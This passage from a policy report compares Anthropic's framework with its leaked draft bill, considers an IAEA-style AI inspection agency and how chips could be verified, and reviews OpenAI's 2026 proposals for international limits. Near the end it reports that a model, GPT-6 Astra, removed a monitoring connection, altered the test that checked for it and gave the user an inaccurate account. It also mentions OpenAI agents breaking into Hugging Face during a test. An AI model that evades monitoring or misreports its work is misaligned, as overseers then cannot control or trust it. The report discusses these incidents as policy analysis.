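The second half of the framework covers defences that would work wherever an attack came from, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for new outbreaks and replacing outdated software in critical infrastructure. These measures address a weakness in the rest of the proposal, because a frontier-only law cannot stop an attacker who has downloaded an open model. Most would need public money or duties on other industries.

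### How the draft bill differs

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a confidential draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a company spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework". *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page text, last edited on 29 September, that does not mention Anthropic. The draft was unfinished, with an empty findings section and penalties that were in brackets or blank.

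The table compares the framework with the draft, using the accounts of Bot Mutiny, Rijo and Hashim for the draft.

| | Framework (June 2026) | Draft bill (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^25 FLOP | Same, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| Evaluator standards | Government publishes standards and perhaps licenses evaluators | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
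| Who pays evaluators | Ideally a common fund or the government | Developers may, if payment does not depend on the result |
| Who may halt a model | An agency, directly or through a court | A federal court in Washington, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Grounds for a halt | Any of the four listed above | A foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage |
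| Length of a halt | Until the developer fixes the problem, in some cases | 45 days at first |
| Agency's power to set standards | Reviews who is covered every year and can update guidance | None over evaluators or what counts as a safe model |
| State laws displaced | Only those on functions that a strong federal law takes over | Those on safety disclosure, incident reporting and evaluation, and any state power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

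The draft kept some of the framework's stronger points. Hashim, who was otherwise very critical, thought its company security provisions were good and that it dealt with escaped models and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act did. Its compute threshold was also lower than that bill's. It would have preempted state frontier rules but, like the framework, left states free to pass broader AI laws on child safety, consumer protection and the ways companies use AI.

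The draft bill omitted the framework's remedies for evaluator shopping. Bullock, who had the same worry about auditors in Illinois, expected evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. The ban on payments that depend on the result would stop an outright bribe, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient.

### Stopping a dangerous model under each text

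Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model gives expert help with growing a dangerous virus, and that users can easily get around its safeguards. Under the framework, this finding of significant risk would be enough for the agency to act, even if nobody knew of a planned attack. Legislators could choose to let the agency restrict the model immediately, with court review afterwards.

The draft would make this much harder. An evaluator who thought the danger imminent would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the Commerce Department. The department would then have to petition the court with its own detailed case. According to Hashim, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how a halt would harm the developer, its users and the public. If the department won, the court could suspend the model for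 an initial 45 days. But if no attack was being prepared, a judge could reasonably decide that the danger was not imminent and refuse to suspend the model.

A developer that skipped its evaluation altogether would also be better off under the draft bill than under the framework. Under the framework, the agency could stop it from releasing further models. Politico's account of the draft gives imminent catastrophe as the only reason for a halt, so the developer would presumably face only fines.

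Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that the judge would not have to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model available. He also thought the draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a frontier model. Today a state could pass a law allowing its courts to suspend dangerous models, or its attorney general could try to persuade a judge that existing law already allows this. The draft would replace both options with a difficult federal procedure.

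The Commerce Department also could not have tightened the rules later. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, argued that a law preempting many state safety laws should at least create federal rules that can change over time. Hashim found the rigidity indefensible because Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had recently said that AI might be able to improve itself without human help as soon as 2027. On that timetable, Congress would have to pass another statute within months.

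### Cimino's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply at length and disputes most of it. Cimino said that a few congressional offices had wanted to see the framework as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic hoped would become law. Mowshowitz thought this made matters worse, because a company usually gets no more than it first asks for.

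Cimino conceded the most on preemption. He promised to revise the wording to make clear that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down. But he defended some preemption as normal, citing federal law on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. These precedents fit the draft poorly, because in both fields the federal government must approve the plant or device before anyone may use it. States gave up some power in exchange for a licensing system, which Anthropic was not proposing.

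Cimino said the company wanted courts to be able to act quickly to halt a model in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace dangers, but also wanted to guard this substantial power against abuse. Mowshowitz replied that a mistake with a frontier model, unlike an ordinary workplace hazard, may be permanent, so the government should be able to stop the model first and argue afterwards. He added that even under workplace safety law, the government can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer.

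Mowshowitz has the stronger argument here, at least by Anthropic's own reasoning. The company chose its four risk categories partly because the harms are hard to reverse, and a mistaken 45-day halt is usually much easier to undo than an epidemic. Still, a halt can seriously harm a company and its customers, and officials could use the threat of one to extract favours without having to defend it in court. Mowshowitz also took that possibility seriously.

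Cimino also pointed out, correctly, that the figures of 50 people and $1 billion came from California law. But in SB 53 they help define the risks that a company must assess and write about, while the draft would use them, together with the word "imminent", to decide when a court could stop a model. A threshold that is sensible for requiring a risk assessment can be too high for allowing a court to act. Cimino accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the threshold.

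### Amodei's December statement

By November, Amodei was asking for considerably more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators working inside companies with employee-like access. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and, more generally, slow the development of frontier models. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argued that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from liability.

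Bullock was not satisfied. He wrote that Anthropic's leaders had always been good at saying sensible things about frontier legislation, but it was now time to judge the company by its actions, according to the Chinese news report *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (华尔街见闻, 2026). Amodei replied on 7 December in a long post on X, which *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reproduces in Chinese.

Amodei took responsibility for two mistakes. He said Anthropic should not have packaged the text so that it looked like a complete bill, and that the preemption clause was too broad. He had not read the draft because he did not regard it as a serious attempt to pass a law. For a real attempt, he said, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that the team went beyond its task,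 but Amodei said he had told it to go ahead and show that the company was serious.

Amodei described his work on SB 1047 in 2024 as evidence of what a real attempt looked like. He had concluded that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral towards it. He wrote several alternative versions of the bill's structure, drafted most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments, tried to soften the other companies' opposition, and later called Newsom to repeat Anthropic's cautious support. This makes Anthropic's part in weakening the bill look more like an attempt to rescue it, although the account is his own and Newsom still vetoed the bill.

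Amodei defended making the government go to court. In his view, agencies that can block products as they please often become lax because nobody forces them to follow a rigorous process, while an agency that has to justify its decisions to a judge works more carefully and may end up stricter. This argument has some merit, but it only supports requiring the agency to justify its decisions. A judge could review a halt after the agency had ordered it, as the FRONTIER Act provides, and the agency would still have to prepare a careful case. Amodei's argument does not justify keeping the model available until the judge rules, or having the judge give no weight to the evaluator's findings.

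### Why the draft was weaker

Hashim and Mowshowitz prefer the explanation that Anthropic fears the government. When the export-control order of 12 June led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, the company also took its Mythos model offline and argued that the government should block models only through a fair and transparent process. According to TNW's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, Anthropic was already in a court fight with the Pentagon, which had blacklisted it as a supply chain risk. A company with this experience would naturally want an independent judge to decide such cases and take its losses into account.

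The June order cannot have prompted the option of requiring court action or the rule against favouritism, because both were already in the framework when Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) covered it on 10 June, two days before the order. The Pentagon dispute might have prompted them. The order could still explain why Anthropic turned court action from one option among several into the only route.

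If self-protection was Anthropic's main aim, the draft also did not serve it very well. Cimino said that the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place, so the administration could have repeated what it did in June. The FRONTIER Act would have protected Anthropic better, because it would make its own procedure the only federal route for restricting a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk. Perhaps Anthropic hoped that officials would find it harder to justify export controls once Congress had provided a proper procedure.

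Ordinary commercial interest is a simpler explanation. Any developer would benefit from lenient evaluators, a high bar for halting its products and fewer state rules, even if no administration had ever treated it badly. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and investors dislike the risk that an official might suddenly withdraw a company's main product.

Critics have accused Anthropic of two different commercial motives. Axios predicted in June that people would accuse it of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance, and after the December statement some social media users worried about open-source competitors. Hashim complains instead that the rules were too weak. The draft fits his criticism better, since self-certified evaluators and a reluctant court would burden Anthropic's large rivals no more than Anthropic itself. But a company trying only to minimise its burden would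 not have asked for strict security duties or a compute threshold ten times lower than California's. It also would not have voluntarily committed, as Anthropic did in the autumn, to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's.

Amodei offers the third explanation, that the company worked quickly and made mistakes. The unfinished state of the text supports this, as does the fact that the preemption clause contradicted a position Anthropic had published in detail only three months earlier. A company planning to abandon that position would have had little reason to keep repeating it in public, where critics could easily compare it with the draft.

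On the other hand, the spokesperson told Politico in October that the draft represented the framework and contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Anthropic called the preemption wording a problem only after outsiders had read it. The main departures from the framework also tend to loosen constraints on developers, whereas careless drafting should have produced some that tightened them. Amodei's admission does not cover the court procedure, which he defended on its merits.

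The breadth of the preemption clause could therefore plausibly be a mistake, but the difficulty of halting a model probably is not, because Anthropic evidently meant to involve a court. Its reasons are much less clear. It could have written much the same clause because it feared political retaliation, wanted to protect its revenue, or sincerely believed that courts make agencies more rigorous. Amodei's own motives also do little to explain the text, since he had not read it.

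Earlier versions of the draft, or the instructions its drafters received, might settle some of this, but neither is public. It is also impossible to know whether Anthropic would have narrowed the preemption clause without the leak. In October Cimino promised revised wording. By December Amodei was no longer sure the company would write legislative text again, and thought it might be better to give members of Congress a looser framework to use in their own bills. He said Anthropic would support or seek to amend state and federal bills according to how well they matched his November principles. Anthropic's lobbyists will have to take a position if Congress receives a bill that sets a federal minimum, lets states go further and allows an agency to halt a model without first going to court.

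## How a nuclear-style inspection agency for AI would work

Under Anthropic's draft bill, a federal court in Washington could suspend an American company's model, but it could do nothing about a model trained in another country. An international agency is supposed to close that gap. OpenAI's founders asked for "something like an IAEA" in 2023, and the comparison has been popular since. The IAEA has wide rights to inspect but very little power to stop anything.

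### What the IAEA does

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses checks called safeguards to verify that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Each state declares what nuclear material it has, where it keeps it, and how its nuclear plants are designed. Inspectors then visit. The IAEA compares the main part of their job to auditing a bank. They check a plant's records against the state's reports, then count, weigh and measure the material to confirm that it is there. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched it between visits. Inspectors may also take environmental samples, because traces of enriched uranium can reveal work that the state never declared.

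Inspectors can more easily confirm what a state has declared than show that it has declared everything. According to the IAEA, its inspectors made more than 3,000 checks in the field in 2024. That year 137 states had both a full safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, which gives the agency more information and access to more places. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them, but in 61 others it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

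Under the IAEA's 1956 statute, inspectors report a breach to the director general, who passes it to the Board of Governors. The board calls on the state to correct the breach and reports it to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. If the state still does not comply, the board can cut off the agency's help and ask for the return of material and equipment, and the members can suspend the state's privileges. Stronger action is up to the Security Council, where China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States each have a veto.

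Iran shows how slow this process can be. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, which the agency had already spent years investigating. Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. The board did not report the breach to the Security Council until September 2026. In *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, Murphy (2026) considered Security Council action unlikely because Russia and China have vetoes. Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, and the agency cannot account for a stock of uranium that, before the attacks, was enough for ten weapons if enriched further.

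The agency's overall record is better than this. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) calls the agency's safeguards extraordinarily successful except in Iraq in the late 1980s, and says they helped reverse most of the breaches they uncovered, though not North Korea's. The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022) counted only six cases of non-compliance up to that year.

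Most of the duties that the IAEA checks come from a separate agreement, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept safeguards, and in return they can use nuclear power. The five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states do not have to accept safeguards, but they have volunteered selected facilities for inspection. Their agreements let them withdraw material from safeguards later.

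The system took decades to build. The agency dates from 1957, and its early safeguards applied to materials and technology that countries had supplied under particular deals, according to NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards*. The NPT came into force only in 1970. In 2005 the board tightened a simplified agreement for states with little nuclear material because it had decided that the old version was a weakness in the system. Fifteen states still used the old version in 2024.

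### The AI equivalents

Proposals for an AI agency mostly copy the nuclear system part by part. The table extends some parallels that Ansari draws.

| Nuclear system | AI equivalent |
|---|---|
| Uranium and plutonium | Advanced AI chips |
| Reactors and enrichment plants | Data centres |
| Enriching uranium | A large training run |
| Accounts of nuclear material | Reports of how many chips a site has and what they are doing |
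| Environmental samples | Measurements of a building's power use and heat |
| Controls on enrichment equipment | Controls on chipmaking machines |
| The NPT | A treaty limiting who may train what |

The comparison between enrichment and training is the least exact. An inspector can measure how far someone has enriched a sample of uranium, but a chip looks the same after a forbidden training run as it did before. Inspectors can therefore count chips to learn what a country could have trained, but they need another way to find out what it did train.

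Belfield proposes an agency and a separate treaty, as in the nuclear system. An International AI Agency would check that each country regulates its own frontier developers properly. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries with approved regulation could import the most advanced chips. Access to chips would reward cooperation, as access to nuclear power does under the NPT. Belfield expects the agency to grow out of existing cooperation between national AI safety institutes, which could begin by testing models together and only later pilot inspections of data centres.

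The international authority that OpenAI proposed in 2023 would go further than the IAEA in one respect, because it could restrict the deployment of an AI system. The IAEA can report a country's reactor to the Security Council but cannot order the country to shut it down.

### Checking an agreement step by step

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a taxonomy published in July, divides verification into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding chips that already exist, and making sure that nobody misuses the chips inspectors know about. (A GPU is the kind of chip most commonly used for AI.) The taxonomy covers only technical feasibility, not law, cost or how to respond to a violation.

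New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all the most advanced processors. Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore register every AI chip before it left. No global register exists yet, but Ansari thinks building one would take only ordinary engineering.

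Ansari gives the same rating to software that checks where a chip is after its sale. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within four milliseconds of the challenge being sent, the chip is at most 600 kilometres from the server. According to one estimate, a system with several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

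Finding existing chips is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them but identified the buildings for only about 15 per cent. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments could presumably do better.

Satellites can reliably spot a data centre with about 10,000 H100s (a common Nvidia chip) or the equivalent, mainly because it needs unusually large cooling equipment for its size. A site with 1,000 has the same sort of cooling units as a hospital or hotel. A hundred chips fit in a shipping container with nothing distinctive on the outside. These estimates assume the owner isn't trying to hide the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think hiding one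 at the upper end would be difficult.

An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations (FLOP) a second in AI training. At 40 per cent of that speed, a site would need about a month to reach 10^24 FLOP with 1,000 chips, 10^25 with 10,000, or 10^26 with 100,000. A treaty limit of 10^24 would therefore be harder to enforce than one of 10^26, because inspectors would have to find 1,000-chip sites that can look like ordinary buildings, such as hotels, rather than only the largest sites, which are quite hard to hide.

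Ansari finds no technical obstacle to inspectors visiting a data centre once they know where it is. Arms control provides a precedent. Uppsala University (2026) reports that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes a similar system for AI, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the leading companies with access to the premises, internal messages, code and records of computer use. This would need no new technology, but it would also give the inspectors an excellent opportunity for espionage. The IAEA's statute forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets or take instructions from any government, whereas these inspectors would come from the two rival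 powers.

Inspectors cannot tell what the chips are computing just by watching the building. Training tends to produce a recognisable pattern of power use and network traffic, and software has identified it with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. But nobody has systematically tested such software against an operator who disguises the pattern. A developer could also split a training run into smaller jobs. Ansari cites a calculation that the 5.8 × 10^23 operations used to train the language model BLOOM could in theory pass as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 each.

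A more thorough check would repeat part of the training. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals and records which data it used in between. An inspector picks one interval, reruns it on a computer that both sides trust, and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy. The inspector would only have to repeat a sample, so this could take fairly little computing power, but researchers have not yet shown that it is secure and practical for frontier training.

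Monitoring built into the chips is the furthest from ready. H100s already have counters that record their operations, but Nvidia designed these for debugging, and an owner could interfere with them. Engineers have proposed a separate processor in a sealed case that would count operations and check the chip's licence. If the licence expired, the chip could be made to run very slowly. No working version exists. Ansari cites an estimate that the feature would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips, so a programme that started now would finish between about 2032 and 2034.

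Governments would also have to trust the hardware. *If you can't trust then verify* notes that decades of arms-control talks between the United States and Russia never produced a chip design that both sides trusted, because each feared that the other's spies would tamper with it. Ansari argues that the chips need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, like a broken seal on a container of uranium.

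Until such hardware exists, people on site would have to do much of the monitoring. Article VII of the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* takes this view because current remote monitoring probably has security flaws. If inspectors could not establish what a group of chips was doing, Koopmanschap and Barten would have them switch off the power, a crude method that works today.

### What the proposals would forbid

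Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals. Four describe verification methods without setting a threshold. The other four, including *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, would each ban training above a certain size, which none of the American or European laws does. The strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligence is likely to cause human extinction if companies build it soon.

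| Proposal | Training it would forbid | Training it would allow under supervision | Limit on computing sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Above 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 to 10^24, with approval and monitoring | More than 16 H100s only in monitored sites |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Above 10^25 | None specified | None specified |
| *A Narrow Path* | Above 10^27 | 10^25 to 10^27, with a licence | 10^19 operations a second |
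| *Keep the Future Human* | Above 10^27 | 10^25 to 10^27, with a licence | 10^20 operations a second |

(The 10^25 ban attributed to Al Ramiah and colleagues is firmer than their own text, which mentions the figure as an example of an initial ceiling. Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so it is probably what they meant.)

Limiting a site's computing speed gives other countries more time to notice a forbidden run. At the limit in *A Narrow Path*, 10^19 operations a second, a run of 10^27 operations would take more than three years, even with the machines at full speed. At 10^20 operations a second, it would take less than four months.

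The proposals cover the supervision of known data centres in more detail than the detection of hidden ones. The plans by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues contain none of the detection measures that Koopmanschap and Barten list, such as satellite surveillance or protection for whistleblowers. Without such measures, an agency could inspect only the chips that countries chose to disclose.

### An agreement to stop

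Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing models, but the limit on new training would be lower than the computation already used for some of them. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about four times the permitted amount. Even an 8-billion-parameter model trained with 7 × 10^23 FLOP, like the one in the earlier example, would need approval and monitoring.

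The limit of 16 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, fits these thresholds reasonably well. On the assumptions above, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days but need almost five years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore break the approval rule fairly quickly, but not the outright ban.

The agreement would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues dislike this but consider it unavoidable because the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability keeps falling, by about threefold each year in their estimate. One invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of this progress. Without a limit on research, the agency would eventually have to monitor home computers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so governments could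 check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Applications such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

If a country broke the rules, the coalition would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could then use other means to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up useful AI, end the American lead and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They think an uncontrolled race would also carry a greater risk of such abuse, because it could leave a handful of people in charge of a superintelligence. They admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

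The companies' versions are much milder. California's law requires developers to publish documents about models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, while Scher and colleagues would forbid training at a hundredth of that level. The agency OpenAI proposed in 2023 was meant to supervise the development of superintelligence, not to stop it.

This comparison raises a problem for the concentration reading. Rules for a few large developers make sense if the danger is mainly misuse of today's best models. But if the danger is superintelligence, and algorithms keep improving, a serious attempt to prevent it soon has to cover small data centres, modest models and individual researchers. A company could reasonably reject the halt because it expects superintelligence to be manageable, but one that fully accepts the alarming forecast has less reason to expect regulation to stay narrow.

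### How well the nuclear comparison holds up

By the time governments designed the IAEA, Hiroshima had shown what a nuclear weapon could do, and physicists knew roughly how much material one required. Chatham House thinks AI lacks a comparably known and measurable danger. This uncertainty makes inspection harder because no amount of computation corresponds to "enough for ten weapons". Scher and colleagues treat the uncertainty as a reason to set low limits on computation. That is sensible if one thinks the danger is great, but it will not persuade a government that doubts the danger.

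Software is also easy to copy. A stolen model can be on a thousand computers by the evening, whereas stolen plutonium does not multiply and its radioactivity helps border guards find it. Ansari mentions that the largest models take up terabytes, which may make an unauthorised transfer somewhat easier to notice, but this helps only a little. The better reply is that an agency should act before training, when the thing to control is still a building full of chips. If a dangerous model already exists, inspectors would have to monitor every large group of chips that could run it.

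A bigger problem for the comparison is that the computation needed for a dangerous training run falls by about two-thirds each year, while the uranium needed for a bomb does not. If such a run takes 100,000 chips today, at that rate it would take about 11,000 in two years, close to the limit of what satellites can reliably find, and about 1,200 in four. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites would fail first. Tracking new chips and supervising known ones would work for longer, so it would help a great deal to start registering chips before many more end up in unknown buildings.

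Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons. An AI agency could still deal with governments, as the IAEA does, because governments can regulate private data centres as they do private reactors. The larger difference is that AI chips have many ordinary uses, so an inspector who examines a cloud company's computers may also see the business of thousands of its customers.

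Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) quotes Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, who thinks an AI version of the IAEA is unlikely because the spread of the technology is hard to control. The best counterargument is that the supply of AI chips is concentrated, which should make AI easier to control than nuclear material in this respect. Belfield points out that each item on the international list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

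That advantage may not last. China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, and Ansari cites a model in which very strict export controls speed up such efforts. Ansari estimates the concentration could erode by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions or 2036 on optimistic ones, roughly when monitoring hardware might be ready. Countries that import chips may also object to a system that lets a few producers switch those chips off.

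The most serious difficulty is getting the great powers to consent. The United States and China have the leading AI developers, and both are among the few countries the NPT exempts from compulsory inspection. An exact copy of the nuclear system would therefore exempt the countries where inspection matters most. Treaties between the United States and Russia are a closer model, but they depend on continued goodwill. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that Russia stopped allowing inspections under the START nuclear treaties in 2023. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

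Scher and colleagues reply that governments would agree if they understood the risk, since a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten them all. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as political will grows. This is possible, but the history of nuclear testing suggests that governments may settle for less. According to War on the Rocks, the Soviet Union offered to accept three inspections a year under a complete test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty that government would tolerate, and neither came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed in 1963 left out underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspections. An AI agreement reached in the same way might cover only what governments can see from outside, which at present means very large data centres.

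## The 2026 proposals for a US-led forum and shared limits

In 2026 Altman made several proposals for international AI rules. In February he proposed an agency like the IAEA, in July a forum led by the United States, in September shared technical standards, and in November limits on how far AI may surpass people. He had also come to expect powerful AI sooner. In 2023 OpenAI's founders thought it conceivable that AI would exceed experts in most fields within ten years. By February 2026 Altman thought early superintelligence might be only a couple of years away.

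### From an agency to a forum

Altman gave that forecast at a summit in New Delhi on 19 February. According to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), he said the world might need "something like an IAEA" to coordinate AI, and that this body should be able to respond quickly to changing circumstances. The phrase came from OpenAI's 2023 essay, which had proposed a threshold for the agency and powers that included inspections and limits on deployment. Altman didn't mention the threshold or the powers in New Delhi, though a short speech leaves little room for such details.

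Altman was more specific in a Financial Times article on 1 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he proposed a forum that would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". Government representatives and independent experts would take part. Altman thought the forum could restrain the labs and guard against commercial pressure to race unsafely.

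Because the forum would offer its members technology, it could enforce its rules by cutting off any member that broke them. The NPT makes a similar bargain with nuclear power, and Belfield would do the same with chips. But access is worth most to countries without a frontier developer, which also have the least AI development to restrain. China, whose companies build their own advanced models, would lose much less by staying out. American developers also wouldn't need the forum's permission to use their own models, so the forum might have more influence over the labs' customers than over the labs.

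A forum that could call on the US government's powers would be a serious regulator of American companies. The export-control order of June had already forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models, and OpenAI had agreed to offer its GPT-5.6 models first to partners the government approved. But other countries might not trust the United States to use these powers impartially. SiliconANGLE called enforcement the open question, because outsiders can see little of what happens in a data centre. It also cited analysts at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, who wanted the G7 governments to accept the industry's help with standards only if any agreement was enforceable.

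### Standards instead of licences

On 9 September Lehane promised that OpenAI would push for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Twelve days later, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, the company called on the United States to lead the work. The company's main concern was recursive self-improvement. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) lists what the standards might cover: how much research inside a company runs without people, which automated research should trigger immediate human review, and how to grade and report incidents.

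CAISI and national industry bodies would develop the standards with the AI safety institutes of other countries, including Britain, France, India, Japan and Kenya. China was not on OpenAI's list. *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Washington was making its own tentative approaches to Beijing at the time, including talks about a possible hotline. The list includes no country whose developers rival America's, though the coalition could presumably expand later.

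OpenAI also said the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Each government would decide whether to put them into its own law, so a country could join the effort without adopting any of them.

OpenAI defended this approach by citing aviation, where countries share technical standards but keep their own authority. A government can make a standard binding by writing it into law, and an agency can punish a breach only if the standard has been defined. But aviation regulators such as the FAA do require approval, which makes the example awkward for OpenAI.

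Altman spoke to the UN Security Council on 23 September. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the meeting as the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Two months earlier, during an internal test, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman asked for rapid incident reporting, secure channels between governments and technical experts, and common standards that would let countries verify compliance.

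Altman also told the council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent, and that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control. None of the laws described earlier requires such a case before training. Taken literally, this standard would probably stop frontier development, since nobody can show that the risk is zero. But OpenAI had excluded approval requirements two days earlier, so each developer would presumably judge whether its own case was strong enough.

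### Limits on superintelligence

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. They also wanted developers to show their safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold.

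They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which they called their "closest approximation of model IQ", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each token, gives a probability to every token that might come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that did come next, and n is the number of tokens, then:

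perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

For three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. A model choosing among four equally likely tokens each time would get the same score. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

Perplexity has two advantages over training compute as a trigger. Better training methods lower a model's perplexity, so the limit would not become outdated just because developers needed less computation. A developer can also measure perplexity during training and stop the run when the model reaches the limit. For a fair comparison, though, every company would have to test its models on the same text, which none of the models had seen in training, and adjust for the different ways models split text into tokens.

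Hooker's point that average error on text does not show when a particular skill will appear also applies to perplexity. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at solving problems without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Comparing models with people is even harder. Language models already predict text better than people do, but that does not show how they compare with people at designing a virus or running a company.

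Perhaps for this reason, Altman and Brockman wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. This criterion is more directly related to the danger than a perplexity score, but it is harder to judge. Huxiu's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, describes two relevant incidents that OpenAI had reported in October. In one, GPT-6 Astra removed a monitoring connection while editing a program, changed the test that checked for it, and then gave the user an inaccurate account of what it had done. OpenAI had no satisfactory explanation. One could argue that monitoring worked, because people found out, or that it was already failing.

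Altman and Brockman did not say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. The Canadian education researcher Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a little unfair, because accepting limits in principle makes it easier for others to demand a specific number, although the proposal cannot constrain any developer until someone sets that number.

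### Weaker powers, wider aims

The table compares the international proposals with the agency in OpenAI's 2023 essay.

| Proposal | Who would be bound | Trigger | Who would enforce it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency, May 2023 | Any effort above the threshold | Capability, or resources such as compute | An international authority that could inspect, require audits and restrict deployment | None |
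| IAEA-like body, February 2026 | Unspecified | Unspecified | The body, with unspecified powers | None |
| US-led forum, July 2026 | Participating countries and companies | Participation | The forum, apparently by withholding technology | None |
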